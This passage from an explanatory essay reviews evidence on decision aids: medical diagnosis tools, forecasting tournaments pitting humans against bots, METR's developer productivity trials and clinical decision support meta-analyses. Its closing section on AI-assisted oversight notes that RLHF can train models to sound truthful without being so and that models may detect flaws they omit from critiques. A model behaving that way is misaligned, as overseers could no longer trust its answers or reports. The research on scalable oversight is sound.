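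The simulation also made it unusually easy to gather information. MAI-DxO chose its own questions and received clear answers, while real patients forget things or contradict themselves. On a ward, an aid may have to work from the doctor's notes. If she never asked about a patient's recent travel, the aid won't have that information either, and its errors will overlap more with hers.

In another *Science* study, published in April 2026, researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model, o1-preview, the real hospital records of 76 randomly chosen emergency patients. According to Hoodline (2026), the model gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67% of cases at triage, when staff first assess a patient, compared with 55% and 50% for two physicians. The model got at least 12 cases in 100 right that the better physician got wrong.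 The researchers graded its diagnoses at three points from triage to admission (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). The gap narrowed as more information arrived, so a doctor may learn more from the same aid at triage than after admission. The model worked from patients' charts, whereas an emergency doctor can also look at the patient.

A systematic review cited by Bentegeac and colleagues found that language models beat clinicians in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic or the clinicians more experienced. Many of those comparisons probably involved models that are now out of date, but the models' weaker showing on realistic tasks is a reason not to apply the 83% figure to ordinary patients.

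Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. According to EconoTimes, patients will interact with the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. Such a study can show whether the AI's assessments contain information missing from the physicians' own, but testing whether physicians would use that information well requires a group of physicians who see the AI's assessments.

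Penda Health, which runs 24-hour clinics in Nairobi, has used language models in routine care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of its AI Consult tool, describes the company's earlier tools. Penda first built decision trees into its electronic records to remind clinicians about some common conditions, but fixed rules could not cover the variety of patients. It then tried an early assistant based on a language model. Care improved in some respects after clinicians received the assistant's feedback, but Penda concluded that the tool had to give feedback at key decisions without causing alert fatigue, the problem that hospitals had with sepsis alarms. Penda also had to work closely with clinicians to get them to use it more.

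Doctors usually open a chatbot in a separate window when a case puzzles them, so they are unlikely to consult it about a wrong diagnosis they feel sure of. AI Consult could catch such errors because it runs automatically as a safety check, but it will also interrupt doctors about some patients they have diagnosed correctly.

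## Forecasters of world events and machine forecasts

Like demand planners, people who forecast elections, wars and exchange rates find out whether they were right, usually within months. In a forecasting tournament, organisers publish questions with deadlines, participants give a probability for each possible answer, and the organisers score the forecasts after the deadline. Researchers can therefore measure whether a machine's forecast improved a person's.

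The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, but 0.25 if she says 90%.

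Some people forecast unusually well year after year. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied them in tournaments and called them superforecasters. The company Good Judgment sells forecasts from a professional team of superforecasters to governments and businesses. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, chooses its own group of professionals for their track record and clear reasoning. However, the main experiments on machine assistance recruited ordinary people online.

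### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test whether people and statistical models could forecast better together. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes the competition's second trial, which ran from April to November 2019 and covered 398 questions on subjects such as politics, conflict, disease and oil prices.

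The researchers randomly assigned 547 participants to three groups. The first saw news articles and charts of past data, the second also saw a statistical model's forecast, and the third could also switch models and adjust the forecast. IARPA's evaluators separately ran a control group of 538 people on another platform that had no charts or models.

Because some questions were much harder than others, Benjamin and colleagues rescaled the Brier scores on each question to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Lower scores are still better.

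| Group | Mean | Median | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Data | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Data and model | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Data and adjustable model | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

The means of the three experimental groups differed by at most a twentieth of a standard deviation, and the control group's mean was better than all of them. The group with the adjustable model did slightly better than the other two experimental groups, but probably not because of the model. Its members did not do well on the questions with data charts, which were the ones with a model to adjust, so their better average must have come from the other questions. They also rarely adjusted the model. Benjamin and colleagues had made it adjustable because Dietvorst and colleagues had found that people accept an algorithm more readily when they can change its forecasts.

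Skilled forecasters seemed to gain from the model. On questions with charts, those who saw its forecasts averaged −0.618, compared with −0.545 in the control group. The group that saw the model but couldn't adjust it also had the lowest 25th percentile in the table, the cutoff for the best quarter of scores. But scores in that group were more spread out than in the others. Its median and 25th percentile beat the data-only group's by more than its mean did, so its worst scores must have been worse. The model may have helped people who knew when to trust it and misled some who didn't.

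None of the groups consisted of professionals. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and received $20 a week for making at least five forecasts. The most accurate could win up to $200 more, but the recruiters cared more about keeping people for eight months than about rewarding accuracy.

Training made a clearer difference. Participants who took a half-hour course on probability and on weighing a model's forecast against their own knowledge later did 0.56 standard deviations better than those who had read popular articles about forecasting. Because the course covered both subjects, it is unclear how much of the gain came from better use of the models.

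### Why the hybrid system won

IARPA judged the competition on pooled forecasts, which combine many people's answers into one. The researchers' best method kept only the most recent 40% of forecasts on a question and gave more weight to people who had good track records and to those who updated often in small steps. It then added the machine forecast, giving it the weight of eight average participants on questions about a data series and four on other questions. This hybrid system had a Brier score of 0.3065, about 10% better than the 0.3398 scored by the best method using only the control group's forecasts.

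Benjamin and colleagues later worked out where this advantage came from by adding one ingredient at a time.

| Forecasts in the pool | Share of the advantage reached |
|---|---|
| Control group only, pooled with the hybrid system's method | 31% |
| Control group and the three experimental groups | 97% |
| Both, plus the machine forecasts | 100% |

The hybrid system pooled about 153,000 human forecasts, including all of the control group's, while the control group had only its own 80,000. Much of the hybrid system's advantage therefore came from using a larger crowd.

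The models may have contributed more than the last 3%, because some of the people added in the second step had seen the models' forecasts. On questions that the researchers' strongest model covered, pooled forecasts from people who could see a model had Brier scores 6% better than those from people who couldn't. Adding machine forecasts to the pool improved scores by another two or three percentage points. None of these gains was statistically significant by itself.

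The models were also limited. Participants could see a model's forecast for only 177 of the 398 questions. The model was a standard time-series method, much like a demand planner's software. It could forecast an interest rate but had no information about a coming election. The competition's rules banned the researchers from tuning models by hand, and new data sources sometimes arrived only a couple of hours before the questions opened. Faulty data led to some extreme forecasts that were badly wrong.

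On questions that had a model, the model was fairly good. On 153 questions, two of the time-series models outperformed the average human forecast and came close to the best pool of people who had not seen a model. The better model and this pool also tended to do well on different questions, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.3. A lack of incremental signal therefore explains the result better on questions without a model than on those with one. On questions with a model, the difficulty was knowing when to trust it. Benjamin and colleagues trained a program to identify the machine forecasts that would do worse than giving every answer the same probability, but its AUROC was only 0.69. A participant looking at a chart would probably have found this hard too.

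Machine forecasts were more useful when there were few human ones. The researchers repeated the analysis after deleting the forecasts of randomly chosen participants, to simulate the same crowd covering many more questions. Pools that included the models lost less accuracy than pools without them.

### Chatbots as forecasting assistants

Language models can discuss almost any question, so they avoid the gaps in coverage that limited the 2019 models. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested them as assistants with 991 people recruited online. In November 2023, participants forecast six quantities for December or the end of the year, including a share index, the number of commercial flights in operation, and the number of migrants arriving in Europe by sea.

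Everyone in the trial had to consult a chatbot at least once. One group had GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. Another had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened). The control group had a much weaker model that refused to make forecasts. The trial therefore compared strong and weak chatbots, and can't show how much either helped compared with working without one.

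Participants who used the good assistant had an average error 24% lower than the control group's, and those who used the deliberately poor one had an average error 28% lower. When the researchers asked the two assistants for forecasts directly, the good one was closer to the truth on all six questions. Its forecast for migrant arrivals was 20% too high, while the poor one's was 471% too high.

Much of this odd result comes from one question about Bitcoin's hash rate, the computing power of its network, which is an enormous number. Many participants gave answers that were far too low, and some may have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price. The median answer in the group with the poor assistant was five orders of magnitude higher, and much closer to the truth. Without this question, error was 41% lower with the good assistant and 29% lower with the poor one. The researchers had not planned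 to leave the question out, so this analysis is less reliable evidence than the first.

The poor assistant still helped, though. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think harder. Having any figure of roughly the right size probably helped too. The poor assistant's own forecast of the number of flights was 46% too high, yet the people who used it had the smallest errors of the three groups on that question. Someone with no idea whether there are 5,000 or 500,000 flights can gain a lot from an estimate that's off by half. A professional would gain much less, because she would look up last month's number first.

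The researchers found no difference in benefit between more and less skilled participants. But they measured skill with a few quick questions and split participants into two halves, so even the more skilled half was far below professional standard.

With the Bitcoin question excluded, the median forecast had an error of 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the poor one. The poor assistant therefore made the pooled forecast less accurate, even though it made individuals more accurate. Pooling partly cancels errors that fall on both sides of the truth, but it doesn't remove a bias that forecasters share from using the same assistant. With the Bitcoin question included, the group with the poor assistant did best, so six questions are too few to show whether a poor assistant makes pooled forecasts worse.

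### Professionals against bots

GPT-4 Turbo was clearly a weaker forecaster than a professional, but AI systems have since become about as good. Metaculus runs regular tournaments in which a team of ten professionals and a team of about ten leading bots answer the same questions. The bots are programs that search the news and prompt one or more language models for a forecast. The professionals have three days per question and can discuss it with each other. The bots have no access to the professionals' forecasts.

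For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability they gave to the correct answer and the probability the professionals gave to it. A score of 0 is a tie. If the professionals gave an event a 60% chance and it happened, the bots would score about −20 for a forecast of 49% and about −1 for a forecast of a little over 59%.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Significant lead for professionals |
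|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The spring 2026 figure comes from 99 questions and has a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37. The interval for spring 2025 was −28.6 to −11.4, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the summer figure and reports that four of the ten professionals individually scored higher than every bot. Nine of them had done so in spring. The choice of bots still matters, since a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

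ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, has produced similar results. Half of its comparison is based on data series such as share prices, and half on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from the company Cassi AI, also became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

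Progress was faster than many forecasters had expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that earlier in 2026, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans, but he reversed his view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He works with an AI forecasting company, but the tournament results support his new view.

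### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment disputes the claim of parity. In Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, the company makes four main objections to the ForecastBench comparison:

- The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the Institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions.
- The superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their method.
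- Many questions, even among those from markets, concern matters such as sports results or temperatures, where data are plentiful. Clients usually ask about new situations with little data.
- An AI may be copying market prices. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown.

The Institute warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026. Metaculus's tournaments largely avoid the first two problems, because current professionals answer the same questions as the bots and can talk to each other. They do not avoid the third, because their questions also resolve within months and may be easier for AI than the questions clients ask. *Not So Fast* cited those tournaments as evidence that professionals still led "by a large margin", but the two seasons published since then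 do not support this.

For the fourth objection, Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest rates. An AI system did about as well as the market, and its written reasoning relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI's forecast was at first below 90%. Rates were cut, but one correct forecast at 100% is weak evidence, because a merely overconfident forecaster would have scored just as well. However, the company says its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

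Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in how they compare with AI forecasts. It says that language models had not equalled its superforecasters in a small sample of its client work. It still uses AI "from question generation to report writing", keeps people involved in all client work, and has argued for combining superforecasters with AI. A professional can therefore think an AI's forecasts are worse than her own and still find it useful for other parts of the job.

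### What a professional gains from an equal

When two forecasters are equally good, each can still improve on the other if they make different mistakes. Suppose a professional and an AI each have an average squared error of σ², measured against the best probability anyone could give, and neither is consistently too high or too low. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of their two forecasts has a squared error of

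σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

With independent errors, averaging cuts the squared error in half. With a correlation of 0.9, it removes only 5%.

Even in the best case, a forecaster would find it hard to notice the benefit of AI. Suppose a professional forecasts events that each have a 70% chance of happening, and her probabilities are typically off by ten percentage points. Her expected Brier score is 0.22, with 0.21 due to the uncertainty of the events and only 0.01 to her own errors. Averaging her forecasts with those of an equally good, independent AI lowers the score to 0.215. She would need about 700 such questions before the gain was twice its standard error. If she tried it for a year on 100 questions and reported no difference, she would be describing her scores accurately, but this would be a measurement failure because the sample was too small to detect the gain.

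It is unclear how much the errors of current professionals and bots overlap. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins on the rest, so the two teams often gave noticeably different forecasts. But both draw on the same news. If a bot mostly repeats the market price and the professional has already looked at the market, the bot's forecast adds no information for her, however accurate it is.

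An AI forecast that tells a forecaster something new helps only if she gives it enough weight, and the national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' experiment gave advice little weight whatever its source. Having a computer average her own forecast and the AI's avoids this problem. *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review of the field, finds that combinations of human and machine forecasts are often more accurate, but that researchers still know too little about how to set the right level of trust or handle correlated forecasts.

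An AI's speed and coverage may be more useful to a professional forecaster than its accuracy. Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that hiring a team of superforecasters for a problem would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, while prediction markets cover only a small selection of questions. The Metaculus bots had 90 minutes per question and ran day and night. A professional could have an AI forecast several hundred questions each morning and spend her time on those where its answer had moved sharply or seemed wrong to her. This would not improve her score on the questions she would have answered anyway, so comparing accuracy on those questions would miss the benefit.

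There appears to be no published controlled trial of AI assistance for professional forecasters. The competition in 2019 and the chatbot trial in 2023 both used people recruited online, and the tournaments compare professionals with AI but don't give them AI to use. A 2026 experiment, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, put 78 students and other adults from Berkeley into teams of three, some with a language model and some without. Some participants with a model adopted its answers, some used it to check a guess they had already made, and others reasoned back and forth with it. Participants chose their own styles, and the more able ones favoured different styles from the rest, so the experiment can't show which style works best.

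Researchers could measure what professionals gain from an AI by having them record a forecast on every question, showing them the AI's forecast on a random half, and letting them revise on both halves. The half without AI would show how much a second look helps by itself. Scoring the AI's forecasts and a simple average of the AI's and the professionals' forecasts would show whether the professionals had left some of the AI's information unused.

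## How users' reports compare with measured effects

A professional forecaster might need 700 questions to notice that an equally good AI is helping her, even though she learns the outcome of each one. Other experts often get less feedback. A radiologist may never learn what a biopsy showed, and a judge cannot see what a jailed defendant would have done if released. When researchers have compared users' opinions of a tool with its measured effect, they have often found a mismatch, sometimes because users overrated the tool.

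### What one person can notice

Suppose a doctor is right in 90% of her cases without an aid and would be right in 92% with it. The aid removes a fifth of her errors, which is a substantial benefit. To detect it, a researcher could compare n cases with the aid and n without it. The standard error of the difference between the two success rates is

√[(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.92 × 0.08) / n]

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. For that, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance and another 0.84 to do so in 80% of trials. Detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 3,200 cases in each arm, or 6,400 in all. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would need 320 working days, and she would have to learn the correct diagnosis every time. If she learned it for one patient in ten, she would need about 14 years.

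An impression based on fewer cases mostly reflects chance. Even if she perfectly remembered her last 100 cases with the aid and her last 100 without it, she would find more errors with the aid over a quarter of the time.

A clinician could better judge an aid's effect by writing down her diagnosis before and after seeing its output. If the aid corrects three answers in 100 and spoils one, about 780 cases are enough to detect the benefit, because she is comparing two answers about the same patient. She would still need to know which diagnosis was correct when the two differed.

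In 96 of every 100 cases in this example, the aid does not affect whether the doctor is right. Usually it confirms a judgment that was already correct, which feels useless. A doctor who rates the aid by her typical experience will miss that it can be worth having even if it is redundant in nearly all cases.

The benefit may also be concentrated in a few patients. Suppose one patient in 2,000 has a dangerous disease, the doctor misses half of these patients, and the aid catches all of them. If she sees 20 patients a day, the aid would prevent about one missed diagnosis a year. That might justify a year of interruptions, but she could easily forget the case or believe she would have caught it anyway.

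Knowing how cases ended may help people learn when an aid is useful. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-analysed experiments in which people worked with an AI. People who saw the AI's explanations but never learned the outcomes did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. People who saw both did 0.30 better, although that gain could be due to chance. None of the experiments randomly assigned who learned the outcomes, so other differences between the studies may explain the contrast.

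### Programmers who thought they were faster

The clearest case of users reporting the opposite of what was measured comes from programming. A coding assistant is not strictly a decision aid, because it does part of the work instead of only advising on it. But to say whether it helps, a programmer, like a doctor, has to imagine how the work would have gone without it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 developers between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers worked on large public software projects that they knew well, having contributed to them for five years on average.

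Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could choose their own tools or use none. They mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours each. At the end, they estimated how much AI had changed their working time. Experts outside the trial also predicted the result.

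| Estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured effect ran from 2% to 39% more time. The size of the slowdown is therefore uncertain, but the developers' belief that they had saved a fifth of their time is far outside that range.

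The developers misjudged the difference AI made, which nobody can observe on a single task. A poor sense of time does not fully explain this error. The measured effect came from the times they recorded for each task, and their forecasts distinguished long tasks from short ones fairly well. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it.

Screen recordings partly show where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may have made it seem faster, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were accepting slower work because it was easier. They did find evidence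 that over-optimism contributed to the slowdown. A developer who believes a tool saves time will keep using it on tasks where it slows her down.

The result depends on the setting. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and developers slowed down more on tasks they were more familiar with. In an earlier trial, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task. AI cut their time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. The researchers had set the task, so the engineers probably had less of an advantage over the AI than people who had spent years on their own projects.

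The experienced developers in METR's trial overrated their tools, so the trial does not support the idea that experts underrate them. It does show that sincere reports from experienced people can be wrong even about whether a tool helps or hinders. Reports may also be too negative, as when Philadelphia providers called a sepsis alarm unhelpful yet changed their patients' care.

### Newer tools and missing tasks

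AI tools improved quickly after the first trial, so METR began another in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the new trial did not produce a reliable answer. The trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (from 15% less to 9% more).

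These figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

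Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for 30 of them and makes no difference to the other 70, so it saves 15% of her time. If she keeps 20 of those 30 tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving will be only about 6%.

The first trial may have had a milder version of the problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls keeping important or daunting tasks out of the study because he might have been randomly assigned to do them without AI. He also left out large, open-ended tasks, where he thought AI might have saved more time.

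Task times were also hard to measure when developers ran several AI agents at once, because they often worked on something else while an agent finished. METR (2026) still judged, mainly from conversations with developers, that AI was probably helping them more in early 2026 than a year before. That inference is reasonable given how much the tools had changed, but it relies on the kind of report that the first trial had found unreliable.

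METR has since tried a design in which every participant uses AI, so nobody risks losing it by joining. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster and were randomly assigned one of two Claude models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the task is fixed, participants can't withhold the tasks where AI helps most. But the pilot compares two AI models with each other, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI.

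Reported gains are larger than most measured ones. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower median answers, between 1.4 and 2 times, for the value of their work. Both can be true, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may favour enthusiasts.

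Reports can also change sharply within a year. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in surveys by the software company Atlassian, even though the tools improved over that period. Developers may have started to count the time they spend correcting AI output, or different people may have answered each survey.

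A user may accurately report an effect that is different from the one an employer cares about. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied records from 718 firms and found that AI tools raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. When programmers used AI agents, colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports a similar study in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. A programmer may therefore be right that she writes twice as much code, even if her company releases little more software than before.

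### Doctors' ratings and doctors' decisions

Few studies both record what professionals think of an aid and measure its effect on the same people. METR knew of only one for AI and productivity, its own 2025 trial. Medicine has several partial comparisons.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw 16 case descriptions, some with no advice, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with an AI's suggested doses, and some with the AI's doses and an explanation of which measurements had influenced those doses.

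The AI's suggestions shifted the doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with no advice. When the suggestions came with an explanation, the shift was 85 ml an hour, so the explanation had no visible extra effect. The doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5, which as a group judgment roughly matches the measured effect.

Individual ratings were much less informative. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely their doses followed the AI's explained suggestions. Their general attitude to AI was not significantly associated with how closely they followed it either. Closeness is an imperfect measure of influence, because a doctor may have chosen nearly the same dose without advice. There was also no agreed correct dose, so the experiment compared opinions with decisions and could not show whether anyone prescribed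 better.

In two experiments with X-rays, the correct diagnoses were known. In *Do as AI say*, physicians received diagnostic advice that was sometimes wrong. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it had the AI label, yet the label made no difference to how much the advice affected their diagnoses. A hospital that relied on the ratings would have wrongly concluded that the radiologists' distrust of AI affected their decisions. Physicians at all levels of expertise often failed to reject the wrong advice.

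Ratings and accuracy matched more closely in the follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. Physicians rated advice more highly when it was labelled as coming from AI, and were most accurate when that advice also came with marks on the image. Their confidence in their own diagnoses hardly changed, so they may not have noticed they were doing better. All the advice was correct this time, so the experiment can't show whether rating advice highly would have led them to accept mistakes.

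Specialists seem to like aids less than other clinicians do, without clearly gaining less from them. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found five studies that compared the attitudes of experts and non-experts, and in four of them the experts found the AI less helpful or trusted it less. Among 17 studies that compared gains in performance, nine found similar gains, two found larger gains for experts, and six found larger gains for non-experts. Attitudes and performance were measured in different studies, so this does not prove that the experts who complained also benefited. Still, a specialist's low opinion of an aid is only weak evidence that it does not improve her work.

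### How typical null results are

Studies in which an aid failed to help, such as SUPPORT or the chest X-ray experiment, attract attention partly because the failure is surprising. Reviews of many studies give a better idea of what usually happens.

In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outperform about 74% of people without it. How people and AI together compared with the better of the two alone varied with the task and with which one was stronger.

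| Experiments | Human with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 |
| Human stronger than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI stronger than the human | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks was not clearly different from zero, as it rests on only 34 effect sizes, but it was significantly better than the result for decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to share, since a person can supply the idea and leave routine drafting to the AI. In most decision experiments, the human and the AI each made the whole decision, and the human then chose the final answer. Only three of the experiments assigned the human and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but three experiments are too few to rule out chance.

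More recent results do not show a steady trend towards complementarity. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues counted only studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis*, which includes almost none of the same studies, again found a loss, which fell from 0.35 to 0.20 when unusual experiments were left out. The gain over the human alone was larger where the AI outperformed the human or where the two divided the work. Crowdworkers benefited less than other participants, so experiments with people recruited online may understate what professionals would gain. These comparisons between kinds of study were exploratory.

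Clinical decision support systems, which have a longer record, include reminders, dosing calculators and drug warnings. Many of them use simple rules. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled controlled trials from 108 studies with about 1.2 million patients. On average, the systems raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. But in the trials that also reported clinical results, such as blood pressure control, the median improvement in those results was only 0.3 percentage points.

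Many clinicians in such trials hardly use the system. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, found that average use was about a third and that only about one trial in eight reported use. If a system changes care only when a doctor uses it, a gain of 5.8 points at one-third use would correspond to a gain of about 17 points when the system was used. Doctors who never opened it would truthfully say that it added nothing.

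### How publication and the choice of baseline shape the picture

Reviewers sometimes count how many trials succeeded instead of averaging their effects. *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management* counted a trial as a success if at least half of its relevant outcomes improved significantly. By that rule, care improved in 25 of the 48 trials that measured it, and patient outcomes improved in 11 of the 36 that measured them. A companion review, *Computerized clinical decision support systems for acute care management*, found that care improved in 22 of 35 trials. A reader could easily conclude from these counts that such systems work about half the time.

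Most trials of an aid can find no significant effect even when the aid works. Suppose ten hospitals install the same aid, and in each of them it raises the share of patients who receive the right care from 40% to 46%. If each hospital runs a trial with 300 patients in each arm, each trial has only about a 32% chance of finding a significant difference, so around seven of the ten will report no significant effect.

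Selective publication can have the opposite effect, making an aid look more useful than it is. In these trials, a difference has to reach about eight points to be statistically significant. If journals published only the trials with significant results, readers would think that the aid raised the share by at least eight points when the true figure is six. The exaggeration would be greatest in small experiments, because they need the largest differences to reach significance.

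In both meta-analyses of human–AI teams, smaller experiments reported larger gains over the human alone, so the average gains that both report may be too high. *AutoAnalysis* also tried a standard method for filling in missing studies and found none to add, but that method can't rule out the problem. Neither meta-analysis found a significant pattern of this kind when the team was compared with the better of the human and the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers and journals care mostly about whether AI improves on the human, so a disappointing result on the stricter test is less likely to keep a study from being published.

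The impression that aids do nothing comes more from the choice of baseline. The same experiments can support both the headline "AI improves human performance" and the headline "humans and AI do worse together". The second relies on the stricter comparison, which is possible for fewer than a tenth of the effect sizes in *AutoAnalysis*. Studies that allow this comparison must use tasks that an AI can complete by itself, so they leave out tasks that neither the human nor the AI could do alone.

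The right baseline depends on the choice being made. If the law requires a judge to set bail, the court can only choose whether to give the judge a score, so the relevant figure is the gain over the judge alone. If a hospital could let software clear some X-rays without a radiologist, it also needs to know how well the software performs alone. Even then, average accuracy may not be enough to decide. As Vaccaro and colleagues note, keeping a person involved can be worthwhile despite lower average accuracy if she prevents a few very serious errors.

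## People who check AI systems with the help of AI

Keeping a person involved to prevent a few serious errors works only if she can recognise them. This is harder when she is judging work she could not have produced herself. A programmer may have to approve code that uses an unfamiliar library, or a scientist may have to judge an analysis based on methods she has never used. In AI-assisted oversight, such people get help from AI, such as a list of possible flaws, a set of sources or a debate between two models. This help is a decision aid because the person still makes the decision, but the work she is judging also comes from an AI.

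AI developers have a particular reason to want AI to help people check AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that if raters can't tell true answers from false ones, this process trains models to sound truthful without necessarily being so.

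### Critiques of code

The simplest kind of help is a critique, a written list of problems in an answer. Saunders, Yeh and Wu (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had planted to mislead them. The results also suggested that even large models may be able to detect flaws that they leave out of their critiques.

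OpenAI then built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticises computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how they trained it:

1. A contractor takes code written by ChatGPT, inserts a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if she had found it in a review.
2. She compares several critiques of the altered code and rates whether each one caught the bug, missed other serious problems, or complained about trivial or imaginary ones.
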